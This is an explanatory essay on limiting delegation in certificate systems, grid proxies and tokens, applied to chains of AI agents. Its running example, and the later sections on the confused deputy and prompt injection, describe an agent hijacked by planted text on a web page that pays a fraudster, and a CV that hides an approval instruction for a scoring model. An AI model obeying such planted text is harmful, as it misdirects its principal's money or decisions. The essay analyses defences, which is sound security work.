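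A path-length limit would not have helped here, because it is in the same field as the flag, and software that skips one skips both. The certificates were sound, and the fault was entirely in the software that was supposed to read them. Sleevi's remark about path-length limits also applies here. Software that doesn't check them fails open, so legitimate sites keep working and nobody notices that anything is wrong.

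Similar faults remained twelve years later. The "Frankencerts" tests of 2014 assembled millions of artificial certificates from pieces of real ones and ran them through several validation libraries to find certificates that some libraries accepted and others rejected. Two of the libraries, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL, allowed the holder of an ordinary certificate in the oldest format to act as a CA. That format has no field for the CA flag, and Cooper and colleagues say that software must either verify by other means that the holder is a CA or reject the certificate.

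A depth limit on agent delegation chains is only as reliable as the least reliable service that has to enforce it. Testing services with chains they should refuse would be worthwhile, since ordinary use consists almost entirely of chains they should accept.

### Yes, no or a number

The designers of SPKI, a certificate system that ties permissions directly to keys, faced the same choice in the 1990s. They split into three camps, according to Ellison and colleagues.

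One camp wanted no control over delegation. A keyholder who has a permission but may not delegate it can still lend out the private key, or run a service that signs requests for the person the ban was meant to exclude. The ban therefore fails to stop delegation and also encourages bad security habits.

Another camp wanted a yes/no control, and gave an example where banning further delegation is useful. Suppose the US Commerce Department has a key that can declare encryption software fit for export, and it delegates this power to manufacturers. The department wants a legal agreement with every manufacturer that holds the power, so it issues certificates only to those that have signed one. If a manufacturer could pass the power on, someone could hold it without having signed an agreement.

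The remaining camp wanted a number, as in pathLenConstraint, to keep a permission from spreading too far. This was SPKI's original design.

The group chose the yes/no control. It argued against the first camp that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. A signing service would still be possible, but a lack of network access might hinder it. The group also argued against a numeric limit because nobody can predict the right depth. For example, a person who wants a temporary key for a laptop needs one more level than the plan allowed for. Ellison and colleagues add that a depth limit gives only loose control over how far a permission spreads, because it does not limit how many delegations each holder makes.

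Under the yes/no rule, each holder who may delegate decides whether the next one may. Ellison and colleagues describe a military firewall that recognises a single key, which belongs to the US Secretary of Defense. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until an enlisted person receives access for one purpose without the right to pass it on. The firewall's owner doesn't need to know how many ranks lie in between. However, the person at the top can't enforce an exact depth. If the firm lets A delegate, it has to rely on A to withhold the same right from B. With a numerical limit, the firm could allow A one level of delegation, and services that checked the limit would reject any further delegation by B, even if A had permitted it.

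For AI agents, the worry about predicting depth becomes stronger, because an agent may choose its subagents in the middle of a task. The case for no control also becomes stronger. An agent is useful only while it is connected to a network, so poor connectivity can no longer be expected to hinder a signing service. Even if locked hardware stops B from copying its key to C, B can still forward C's requests as its own.

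### Asking instead of blocking

Karp (2026), a long-standing advocate of permission-based security, returns to the no-control argument in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* and criticises SPKI's yes/no flag by name. Karp argues that a ban assumes knowledge of how another organisation works internally. A maximum depth of three may suit everyone today but break when a supplier adds a step in which a second system countersigns each order. A list of permitted delegates breaks when the supplier reorganises.

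In Karp's best example, a user has permission to query and update a database and is already at the maximum delegation depth. The user wants to run a query with a program they only partly trust. Delegating only the right to query would be sensible, but it would exceed the depth limit, so the user is tempted to give the program the full credential. The program could then change the database in the user's name, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had acted. If the system prevents credential sharing, the user can still forward the program's requests, which adds a hidden step to the chain.

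Karp would replace the ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate" or "Please follow this policy when you delegate." People who need to break the rule would give a reason, and the system would log the exception. The owner could then see from the logs where the rule doesn't fit the work. Karp's evidence is years of consulting and the observation that most people want to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs. There are no figures on how often blocked users share credentials, so it is hard to say how much security a ban typically loses.

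A request only works on people who read it and care. Nobody at TurkTrust decided to break a rule. A faulty template created the CA, and a firewall signed the false certificate automatically. A request in the intermediate's certificate would have changed nothing, while a limit of zero would have made browsers refuse the false certificate at once. Something like Karp's monitoring did happen, since Chrome reported the false certificate to Google, but TurkTrust revoked the accidental CA twenty days after the firewall had used it. An agent that follows a fraudster's planted text is in a similar position to the firewall. It may ignore the request or give a convincing justification for breaking it, and the payment will have gone through before anyone reads the log.

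Forwarding requests has more merit than Karp allows. In the export example, a manufacturer might secretly sign declarations for a partner with its own key. The Commerce Department could still hold the manufacturer to its signed agreement, because the manufacturer's key appears on each declaration. A ban on delegation can't keep an outsider from influencing what gets signed, but it does mean that a known party has signed the result. This matters more for a payment than for a database query. For a query, a missing record may do more harm than an extra hop.

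A limit for agents could meet part of Karp's objection by copying the rule for self-issued certificates. When a CA certifies its own new key, that certificate doesn't count toward the path length limit. The limit for agents could ignore hops within one company and count only those that pass a permission to another company. The laptop key then wouldn't count, nor would a countersigning step inside the supplier's own systems or a restricted token for a half-trusted program that the user runs. The company would still answer for whatever its own agents did. This rule needs a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the same company, because otherwise an outsider could pose as an internal agent. For certificates, the test is whether the issuer's name and the holder's name match.

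### Depth without width

Suppose a depth limit allows three levels of subagents below the first agent, and each agent that may delegate takes on ten. The first level then has 10 subagents, the second has 100 and the third has 1,000, for a total of 1,110. With *b* subagents per agent and *d* levels, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*.

| Subagents per agent | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
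|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,550 | 127,550 |

Reducing the depth doesn't cap the number of subagents either, because an agent limited to one level could still delegate to 1,110 subagents directly. Similarly, an intermediate CA with a path-length limit of zero can sign any number of website certificates.

Depth is easier to control than width because a relying party can check depth from the chain it receives. In the earlier example, the browser needed only three certificates to see that J was one CA too many. A relying party can't tell from one chain how many others branch off from the same permission, so limiting the total requires somebody to count them all. For agents, the service that issues the tokens could do this, provided that every subagent has to get its token there.

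The number of agents matters most when they can all spend. If each of the 1,110 subagents had its own $3,000 limit and no service added up their spending, they could cost the firm $3.33 million without any of them exceeding its limit. A depth limit is better suited to a different problem, the number of successive choices the firm has to rely on. Subagents that A chose itself all depend on one chooser, however many there are.

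### Where a limit for agents could go

The two agent standards, token exchange and A2A, have no counterpart to pathLenConstraint. A2A leaves such limits to the companies that use it, and token exchange doesn't limit how deeply its "act" fields can be nested. Token exchange has an optional "may_act" field that names a party allowed to become the next actor. This field controls who may receive the permission, not how many times it may be passed on, so it is open to Karp's complaint about suppliers that reorganise.

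Under the token exchange standard, earlier actors may not affect the access decision, so a payment service may not refuse a token for having too many nested fields. That leaves the authorization server, which can count the fields when an agent asks for a new token and decline to issue it. The advantage over certificates is that a token exceeding the limit is never issued, whereas an intermediate CA can sign a certificate that exceeds the limit and the browser has to catch it afterwards.

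The advantage holds as long as one server handles every hop. If A's company and B's company run separate servers, B's server has to receive the remaining count from A's and honour it. A signed number in the token itself, which every server and service could read and nobody could raise, would reduce this dependence. Proxy certificates, which let a user's program act in the user's name, use a counter of this kind for their own chains. For agents, the standards would also have to permit services to act on the number, and the history of Internet Explorer suggests that some services would fail to do so.

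Any limit on chain length applies only to permissions passed between agents, so it doesn't cover ordinary messages. B can send C a message describing the task, then use its own token to carry out whatever C replies. This creates no new token, and because A2A lets B keep its inner workings hidden, A can't tell that it happened. C has the same influence on the purchase as before, although the payment is made with B's token.

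### The parts purchase with a limit

Suppose the firm had given A a limit of one further delegation. A could still hand the sourcing to B, but when B requested a token for C, the authorization server would refuse. B doesn't handle payments, so it would have to return the payment step to A. A could then delegate it directly to C, which would be only one delegation below A. C would look up the supplier's payment details, read the same web page and quite possibly pay the same fraudster $2,800.

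The firm would have gained something from the detour, because A would now know that C exists and would have chosen it. A could then ask for the supplier's details before releasing the money, which it couldn't do under the original arrangement. But the limit doesn't make A ask, and a busy agent might pass the payment on as B did.

B might also avoid the detour by lending C its own token. The payment service would then record the payment as B's and have no record of C. For the firm, this is the outcome Karp warns about, although the missing record would also make it harder for B's operator to blame C's operator.

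A stricter limit of zero would keep the whole job with A. That would keep two companies out of any dispute about the loss, but A would have to find the supplier's payment details itself and could come across the same planted text. A might resist the text even though C did not, but the firm shouldn't count on that if both run on the same model. A rule that money could go only to suppliers the firm had already approved would have blocked the payment however long the chain was.

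## Permissions that shrink at each step

A rule that limits payments to approved suppliers works only if it reaches agent C. But the firm gives its instructions to agent A, and C gets its permission from B. If A or B can drop a restriction when it delegates, the firm depends on both of them to pass the rule on.

Attenuation means passing on only part of the permission one holds. A system can trust agents to do this, or it can have the relying party work out what permission each grant in the chain gives, so that an agent's attempt to pass on more than it holds has no effect.

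### Combining two grants

SPKI, which ties permissions directly to keys, takes the stricter approach. Ellison and colleagues write each grant as five fields: the issuer *I* who gives the permission, the subject *S* who receives it, a yes/no field *D* for whether the subject may delegate, the permission *P* itself, and the validity dates *V*. Two grants then combine into one:

⟨*I*₁, *S*₁, *D*₁, *P*₁, *V*₁⟩ + ⟨*I*₂, *S*₂, *D*₂, *P*₂, *V*₂⟩ → ⟨*I*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂⟩

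The symbol ∩ means intersection, or whatever both grants allow. The intersection of their dates runs from the later start to the earlier end. The rule applies only if the subject of the first grant is the issuer of the second (*S*₁ = *I*₂), the first grant allows delegation (*D*₁ = yes), and the two grants overlap in both permission and dates.

The result has the form of a direct grant from the first issuer to the last subject, so the relying party can combine it with the next grant in the same way. After *n* grants the permission is *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ, which can't be wider than any grant in the chain. Suppose that in the parts purchase B mistakenly writes C a grant for more than B holds:

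| Grant | Terms written in the grant | Terms after combining |
|---|---|---|
| The firm to A | $5,000 until Friday, may delegate | $5,000 until Friday, may delegate |
| A to B | $3,000 until Wednesday, may delegate | $3,000 until Wednesday, may delegate |
| B to C | $10,000 until Sunday, may not delegate | $3,000 until Wednesday, may not delegate |

The payment service doesn't have to detect B's mistake, because the calculation removes its effect. The last row would yield no permissions if A had forbidden B to delegate. It would also yield none if B's grant to C started on Thursday, because its dates would not overlap with those of A's grant to B.

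In SPKI a permission is an ordered list, and software intersects two permissions by comparing their lists element by element. If one list is longer, the intersection keeps its extra elements. The firm might write (pay, machine parts, at most $5,000, approved suppliers), and A might write only (pay, machine parts, at most $3,000). The intersection is (pay, machine parts, at most $3,000, approved suppliers). The supplier rule therefore still applies to C, even though A left it out. This works only if everyone designs the lists so that each added element restricts the permission.

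The software also compares grants literally. If the firm's grant covers "machine parts" and B's grant to C covers "bearings", the software treats them as two different strings and C can buy nothing. The companies in the chain could agree on labels such as "machine-parts/bearings" and write the wider grant as everything that begins with "machine-parts/", a form that SPKI supports. Without such an agreement, they may be tempted to use SPKI's wildcard, which matches anything. A grant that consists of a wildcard passes on everything its issuer holds, and the software will accept it.

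SPKI can also require several parties to agree. A grant can name *N* subjects and take effect only when *K* of them have delegated to the same key. The firm could issue its payment permission jointly to A and its finance department, and require both to delegate it. C could then pay only after each had signed a grant to it, so the finance department could check the supplier first.

### Which names a CA may sign for

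The web's certificates have a name constraints field for the same purpose. According to Cooper and colleagues, it may appear only in a CA's certificate and applies to every certificate further down the chain. It can list permitted names, excluded names or both, and an exclusion overrides a permission. A CA whose only permitted domain is example.com can sign for mail.example.com but not for a bank's domain. Each later CA can narrow the range of names but never widen it, because a name must be on every permitted list in the chain and on none of the excluded lists.

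This would have suited many of the organisations that held CA certificates in the early 2010s. On 22 March 2013, browsers trusted 1,832 CA certificates held by 683 organisations. Only about a fifth of these organisations were commercial CAs. The rest included universities, libraries and museums, most of which presumably needed certificates only for their own sites. Yet only seven of the 1,832 certificates had name constraints, and three of those were for testing. By contrast, 57% of the certificates had path-length limits.

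A certificate without a name constraint lets its holder sign for any name on the web, so a certificate authority (CA) had to add a constraint deliberately. A constraint restricts only the types of name it mentions, so a CA that limited a customer to certain domain names but forgot numerical internet addresses left the customer free to sign for any such address.

Another reason constrained CA certificates were scarce is that CAs had little business incentive to issue them, according to *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020). A company that has one can issue certificates for its own sites without going back to the CA, so the CA probably sells fewer certificates.

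The other cause the survey gives is poor browser support. Cooper and colleagues require software to handle constraints on an older type of directory name, but only recommend that it handle constraints on domain names, the kind browsers need. They also require CAs to mark the field critical, so software that can't process the constraint must reject the certificate. But *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) cites an earlier study in which Firefox was the only major browser that checked name constraints. It adds that a weakness in the standard could let a dishonest CA escape its constraint even where a browser did check.

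Partial checking also caused problems. Developers who wanted to create a constrained CA that nobody could abuse first released BetterTLS, a set of public tests, in 2017. They found that some programs checked one field of a website's certificate against the constraint but also accepted a site's name from another, older field, where a CA could put a forbidden name. Other programs accepted a certificate with an excluded name as long as it also had an acceptable one. When the developers repeated the tests in December 2021, a version of the download tool curl still let some forbidden addresses through, while several other programs rejected valid certificates.

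A constraint can be abandoned sooner when software wrongly rejects what it should allow than when software checks the constraint too loosely, because users notice the rejections. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, describes such a case in *Upcoming intermediate changes*. Its first intermediate certificates excluded .mil, the US military's domain, but had no list of permitted names. Windows XP treated the missing list as permitting no names and rejected every certificate underneath, which made the sites of all the CA's customers unreachable for some visitors. The easiest repair was to remove the constraint, so in March 2016 the CA switched to new certificates for the same keys without it.

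### India's CCA and the limit that Google imposed

Name constraints had more effect when browser makers imposed them on a CA after a failure. Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) reports that the company learned on 2 July 2014 of false certificates for several of its domains. They came from India's National Informatics Centre (NIC), which held intermediate certificates from the Indian Controller of Certifying Authorities (India CCA). Microsoft's root store included India CCA, so most programs on Windows trusted the false certificates. Chrome would have rejected those for Google's sites because it ran an extra check on their keys.

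India CCA revoked NIC's intermediate certificates on 3 July. Five days later it reported that a compromise of NIC's issuing process had produced four false certificates, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo. Google knew of other false certificates and concluded that the extent of the breach was unknown. It announced that a future version of Chrome would accept India CCA's root only for seven domains and their subdomains, including the Indian government's gov.in, the academic ac.in and the central bank's rbi.org.in.

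This limit was built into Chrome rather than into any certificate, so India CCA didn't have to agree to it or reissue any certificates. Chrome would reject another false certificate for Google or Yahoo even if nobody had discovered it yet. The limit didn't protect people using other browsers, and it couldn't stop a false certificate for a site within the seven domains, one of which belonged to the Bank of India.

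Ayer, in *What Will Happen to WoSign?*, calls such a sanction a "regional death penalty". Google and Mozilla had used it in 2013 on ANSSI, the French government's CA, after somebody used one of its intermediate certificates to intercept encrypted traffic. They restricted ANSSI to issuing certificates for .fr and the domains of French territories. Ayer doubted that the sanction could work for WoSign, because WoSign had issued certificates worldwide and any narrow set of domains would have been unfair to its customers.

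A payment service could treat agents similarly. After an incident at C's company, it might accept that company's agents only for payments under $500 to suppliers they had paid before. Like the limit on India CCA, this restriction would suit a specialist with predictable work better than a general assistant that might buy anything.

### Grid jobs that delegated to other jobs

Scientific computing offers a closer precedent for agents. A computing grid pools machines at many institutions, and a program on one machine often needs to fetch data from another or start work there. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Steve, an engineer who asks a transfer service to move large files between storage machines while he is offline. The storage machines recognize Steve but not the transfer service. He keeps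 his private key on a smartcard and doesn't want to hand it over.

He can give the service a proxy certificate instead:

1. The transfer service generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to the program on Steve's laptop.
2. The program uses Steve's key to sign a certificate for it. Neither side sees the other's private key.
3. A storage machine checks the chain from a CA it trusts to Steve's certificate, and from there to the proxy.
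4. The service can sign a further proxy for a storage machine in the same way, so that this machine can connect to another one on Steve's behalf.

None of this makes Steve a CA. A proxy can sign only other proxies, and its CA flag must not be set to yes. A critical field identifies it as a proxy, so software that doesn't support proxies should reject it.

The same field specifies how much of Steve's authority the proxy inherits. An inheritAll proxy inherits all of it, while an independent proxy inherits none and can do only what somebody grants it separately. Steve can also write a restriction into the certificate, for instance that the service may read only the source files and write only to their destinations. An attacker who broke into the service could then damage those copies but couldn't start jobs in Steve's name.

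The field can limit the number of further proxies, much as a path-length limit does for further CAs. Steve can also give the proxy a short lifetime, which mattered because the standard provided no way to cancel it early.

Tuecke and colleagues work through a small case to show how the rights combine. Suppose Steve may use files 1 and 2, and he signs a proxy whose policy covers files 1 and 3. Somebody with authority over file 4 separately lets the proxy read that file. The proxy's rights are what it received in its own name plus the intersection of Steve's rights with the policy:

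{4} ∪ ({1, 2} ∩ {1, 3}) = {1, 4}

The policy excludes file 2, and file 3 is excluded because Steve never had access to it. File 4 shows that attenuation limits only what an agent inherits. If C already has an account with the payment service, for example, narrowing the permission it gets from B doesn't restrict its use of that account.

### Why users rarely restricted their proxies

Few people seem to have used these restrictions. *A Mediated Definite Delegation Model allowing for Certified Grid Job Submission* (Schreiner, Betev and colleagues, 2011) reports that proxies across the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from CERN's particle collider, relied on unrestricted delegation. The paper describes general practice and doesn't count proxies, so the share that users restricted is uncertain.

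Schreiner and colleagues examined the part of this grid that served ALICE, one of the collider's experiments, with about 1,000 users and 75 computing centres in 33 countries. At each centre, a "pilot" program fetched users' jobs from a central queue and ran them one after another. Because the pilot had to save results in each user's name, its proxy could impersonate any ALICE user. The pilot also ran the jobs under its own local account without isolation, so any job could copy the proxy and use it to submit new jobs. One physicist, or somebody who had stolen that physicist's credentials, could therefore impersonate every other user.

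The standard's design helps explain why users rarely restricted proxies. Tuecke and colleagues did not define a language for restrictions, leaving that to the people who needed one. The only options they required every relying party to understand were inheritAll and independent. A storage machine that did not recognize a restriction had to refuse the request or ignore the proxy altogether. Of the ways to pass on authority, only inheritAll was sure to work everywhere, so a user who restricted a proxy risked having a job fail overnight on a machine in another country.

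By the 2020s, people who built grid software could overlook the option. *Coffea-Casa* (2023), which describes a system for analysing collider data, states that a proxy cannot store its own authorised capabilities, although the 2004 standard has a field for them. An agent standard could repeat the mistake if it offers an optional field for restrictions but defines no common vocabulary for them.

### Why the grids moved to tokens

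The grids eventually replaced proxies with tokens, partly because proxies could not be restricted in practice. *WLCG Authorisation from X.509 to Tokens* (2020) mentions the effort researchers spent learning to manage certificates, outdated protection of their personal data, and the growing difficulty of connecting grid software to outside systems. Researchers were also already used to logging in through a web page and approving access, as they would with OAuth. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues, 2025) adds that proxies became increasingly hard to support because industry never adopted them.

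Since early 2023, Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, has used tokens for all the grid jobs it starts. Each job gets a token that lasts three hours and lists what the job may do. As with a proxy, any site can check the token's signature without contacting the issuer. Dykstra and colleagues regard this as essential on a grid, where a central server would otherwise have to answer a query for every check.

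As with proxies, users can ask for a token with fewer permissions or fewer permitted destinations, but they don't have to. The main change is that a user who doesn't ask for restrictions gets only the permissions attached to a role in one experiment, rather than everything the user may do, as with an unrestricted proxy.

This required a lot of infrastructure. A database at Fermilab records what each person may do and passes this to the token issuer. A secured server stores credentials that last four weeks and can be renewed indefinitely, and uses them to fetch new three-hour tokens for running jobs. The developers found no existing program that could do this for jobs submitted from a command line, so they wrote one. They decided against shorter token lifetimes because staff need time to fix a broken service before the jobs' tokens expire.

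Automated jobs needed another service to get tokens to the right machines. *A Managed Tokens Service for Securely Keeping and Distributing Grid Tokens* (2025) explains that the service replaced a similar one for proxies, so not all of this overhead is due to tokens. Any short-lived credential needs something to renew it when a job outlasts it.

### Letting the holder narrow a token

Fermilab's jobs get their narrower tokens from a server. Agents could do the same, or they could narrow the tokens they already hold without contacting a server.

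Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, allow the second. They rely on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a key and a text. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to the firm and keeps a secret key *k*. The codes build on each other:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, serial number)

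*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most $5,000, until Friday")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "at most $3,000, until Wednesday")

The firm holds *t*₀, adds the first restriction and gives A the serial number, the restriction and *t*₁. A adds the second restriction and gives B the whole text with *t*₂. B can add a third restriction by using *t*₂ as the key for the next code, but it can't remove A's restriction without *t*₁, which B never receives and can't recover from *t*₂. When a request arrives, the payment service recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the last code and checks the request against every restriction in the text. If B had added "at most $10,000", C would still have to stay under $3,000.

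The weakness is that any service that can check a macaroon must know the secret key *k*, which also lets it create unlimited macaroons. This suits a company that issues tokens for its own service. It is awkward for a purchase that might go through any of several payment companies, because each would have to trust the others with the key or issue its own macaroon.

Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks, and each block specifies the public key that must verify the next one. The holder also receives the matching private key and can use it to add a block of restrictions. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can check the whole series without being able to issue tokens. With Biscuit's usual signature method, each block adds roughly 100 bytes for a signature and a key, plus the text of the restrictions, and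 the relying party has to spend time checking one more signature.

Researchers are now adapting these formats to agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such systems. One, CAPMAS, selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening them. Another, AIP, uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular tool calls.

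Zhou and Zhang point out that choosing the permissions may depend on a language model, whereas cryptography enforces the limit on later agents. Cryptography prevents B from exceeding the permissions A gave it, but A may have chosen them badly. Choosing well is hard at the start of a task, when A and B may not yet know which supplier has the parts or what they cost. Permissions narrow enough to be safe may therefore be too narrow for B to finish the work.

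A could avoid this by delegating in stages. It could first give B permission to search catalogues and ask for quotes, but not to spend money. Once B has proposed a supplier, A could issue a second permission for one payment of $2,800 to that supplier's account. C would then have nothing to decide, and planted text on a web page could not redirect the money. However, B would have to come back to A in the middle of the job.

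### Asking a server for each token

Under OAuth token exchange, the authorization server narrows the permissions when B asks for a token that C can use. The server can apply rules that have changed since the firm issued its grant. It can also translate between vocabularies, for example by treating "bearings" as a kind of machine part.

But token exchange has no equivalent of the SPKI rule, so the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one. A badly configured server could give C more permissions than B had, and a payment service that receives only the new token could not detect the error. With a macaroon or a Biscuit, the token carries the earlier restrictions and the payment service checks them itself.

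| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the permission | Any holder | Any holder | The server, when a holder asks |
| Requests to a server at each hop | None | None | One |
| Who can check the token | Services with the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the server's public key, if the token is signed |
| Main cost | Services must share a secret or issue separate tokens | Tokens grow with every hop | The server must be reachable and must know every agent |

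There is no accepted benchmark for these designs on chains of agents, but the delay they add can be roughly estimated. An HMAC on a short text takes around a microsecond on an ordinary processor, and checking a signature takes perhaps a hundred microseconds. A request to a server in another city takes tens of milliseconds. Three successive token exchanges might therefore add a tenth of a second, which users would be unlikely to notice if each agent's language model takes several seconds to respond.

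Depending on the server is a bigger problem than the delay. In the earlier example of 1,110 subagents, the server would have to handle 1,110 exchanges, and an outage would stop every new delegation. The server would also need to recognise agents from companies it has never dealt with. Offline narrowing avoids these problems, but no server has a record of C until C makes a request, and cancelling C's token is harder.

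Neither design requires an agent to narrow the permissions it passes on. B can forward its own token to C unchanged, which is quicker than deciding what C needs. The history of proxies suggests that many agents will do this unless their developers make a narrower grant the default. Some systems avoid the problem by never giving agents the credentials. In MiniScope, which Zhou and Zhang describe, an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes the permitted requests for the agent.

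### Ten subagents and one budget

Suppose A delegates to ten subagents and caps each one's spending at $3,000. Every cap is below A's own $5,000 limit, so every grant passes the SPKI rule, but together the ten can spend $30,000.

The rule compares each grant only with the one above it, so grants to several subagents can add up to more than the original cap. A single subagent could also overspend by making ten payments of $3,000 if the payment service checks each payment against the cap separately. The token can't keep a running total because its holder could present an older copy that shows nothing spent.

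A could divide the money in advance and give each of its ten subagents $500. The caps then add up to $5,000, and the payment service only has to keep a separate total for each subagent. But a subagent that finds a $700 part can't buy it, even if the other nine have spent nothing. The firm also has to rely on A to do the sum correctly. If A hires twenty subagents at $500 each, every grant is again valid and the total is $10,000.

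A strict limit needs a shared counter. The payment service records how much remains of the firm's original $5,000, and every token that descends from that grant carries the grant's serial number. At each grant in the chain, the total spent by the holder and everyone below it must stay within the grant's limit. Suppose B has a limit of $3,000 and C pays $2,800 under it. This leaves $200 for B and anyone B hires, and $2,200 for A and everyone below A. If another subagent, D, with its own $3,000 limit from A, then asks to pay $2,500, the service refuses because the payment, though within D's limit, exceeds A's remaining budget.

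The service must also handle requests one at a time. If two subagents each ask to pay $3,000 at the same time, and the service checks the $5,000 balance for both before deducting either payment, it approves a total of $6,000. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a budget and a history for each session. Its guarantee about combined actions holds only if the restrictions are adequate and the system decides on requests one at a time.

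If the connection fails and C gets no reply after sending a payment, it can't tell whether the money went out, and trying again might pay the supplier twice. The service can avoid this by giving each payment its own number and treating a second request with the same number as a repeat. It can also set the money aside when the request arrives and release it if the payment fails.

This is simple enough when one payment service handles every payment. If the agents can spend through several services, those services must check a shared counter before each payment, or the firm must divide the budget among the services and accept that some of it may go unused. For many firms, the easiest option may be an ordinary prepaid account with $5,000 in it, since the bank already tracks the balance.

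A shared counter makes offline tokens less appealing, because a server has to check every payment anyway. But delegation can still happen offline. A could narrow B's token and B could narrow C's, and nobody would need to contact the counter until C tried to pay. Macaroons support this with a restriction that the holder can satisfy only with fresh proof from another named service, which here would be the one that keeps the budget. Reading a catalogue would need no such proof, but a limit on the total number of customer records that A and all its subagents may read would need a counter too.

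## How an agent can misuse a valid permission

A shared counter would have stopped the ten subagents from overspending, but it would have let C pay the fraudster, because the $2,800 payment was within every limit in the chain.

Certificates seldom fail this way. When a browser accepts a certificate chain it shouldn't, usually someone has stolen a key or a CA has signed something it should have refused, so there is a false signature or certificate to find and revoke. C's credentials were all valid, and the fault lay in what C did after reading a web page. People can deceive a CA too, but a CA only has to decide whether an applicant controls a domain, and it can follow a fixed procedure. C had to work out whom to pay, and anything it read while doing so could affect its decision.

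### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is usually called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

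A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's example is a compiler at Tymshare that had two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in a particular directory. He traces the problem to these two sources, because the compiler couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because the programmers couldn't list every sensitive file in advance and some users had good reason to write to that directory. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

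Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't give the compiler one.

Agent C was in much the same position as the compiler. It got its power to pay from B and the account number from the fraudster. Under Hardy's remedy, whoever supplies the power to pay would also have to specify the payee. A could do this by issuing a permission for one payment to one account, as in the staged delegation described earlier. But Tymshare's users knew which file they wanted, whereas the firm doesn't know the supplier's account number and wants an agent to find it. If B finds the number on the fraudster's page, A will issue a permission that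 names the fraudster's account. The remedy still helps, because it gives A a specific account number to compare with the firm's own records before any money moves.

### Why a language model is easy to confuse

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that a language model will read. It resembles an older attack on databases, SQL injection, in which somebody types a command into a web form and the database carries it out. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never treats typed text as a command.

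In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant can hide a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve them. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give such sentences less weight, but both methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do.

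Most attempts to hijack an agent through planted text fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 such attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% worked. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant, and some strategies worked on several families of models.

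Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 browser tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of such attacks. But a fraudster doesn't need to succeed against any particular firm, and at a 2% success rate, planted text that reaches 1,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them.

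David C repeats a rule that two developers worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, agent C would lose the power to spend the firm's money as soon as it opened the fraudster's page. It would also lose that power when it opened the real supplier's page, so something that had not read the web would have to approve the payment.

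### A task has no exact translation into permissions

The firm's token didn't require the supplier to be genuine, and writing a better token is hard because an agent can reach the same goal in different ways. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted service. Using the hosted service discloses the records to another company, and the assistant might not choose between the two until after it has received its permissions.

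*Overlaying Governance*, a 2026 paper on delegation rules for agents, observes that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain which resources it can reach. The paper therefore builds its rules from limits that software can check, such as access to only some resources, an expiry time or a second party's approval, but none of these can express the requirement that a supplier be genuine.

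One remedy is to send the purpose of the task along with the permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) puts the purpose in a signed record that the system creates at the start of a session. The record describes the task and lists the kinds of action and resource the task needs, along with anything off limits. A gateway between the agents and their tools compares every proposed action with these lists. If a language model is given an instruction such as "always ask before deleting", other text can override it. The gateway runs outside the model, so it blocks a forbidden call regardless of what the model has read.

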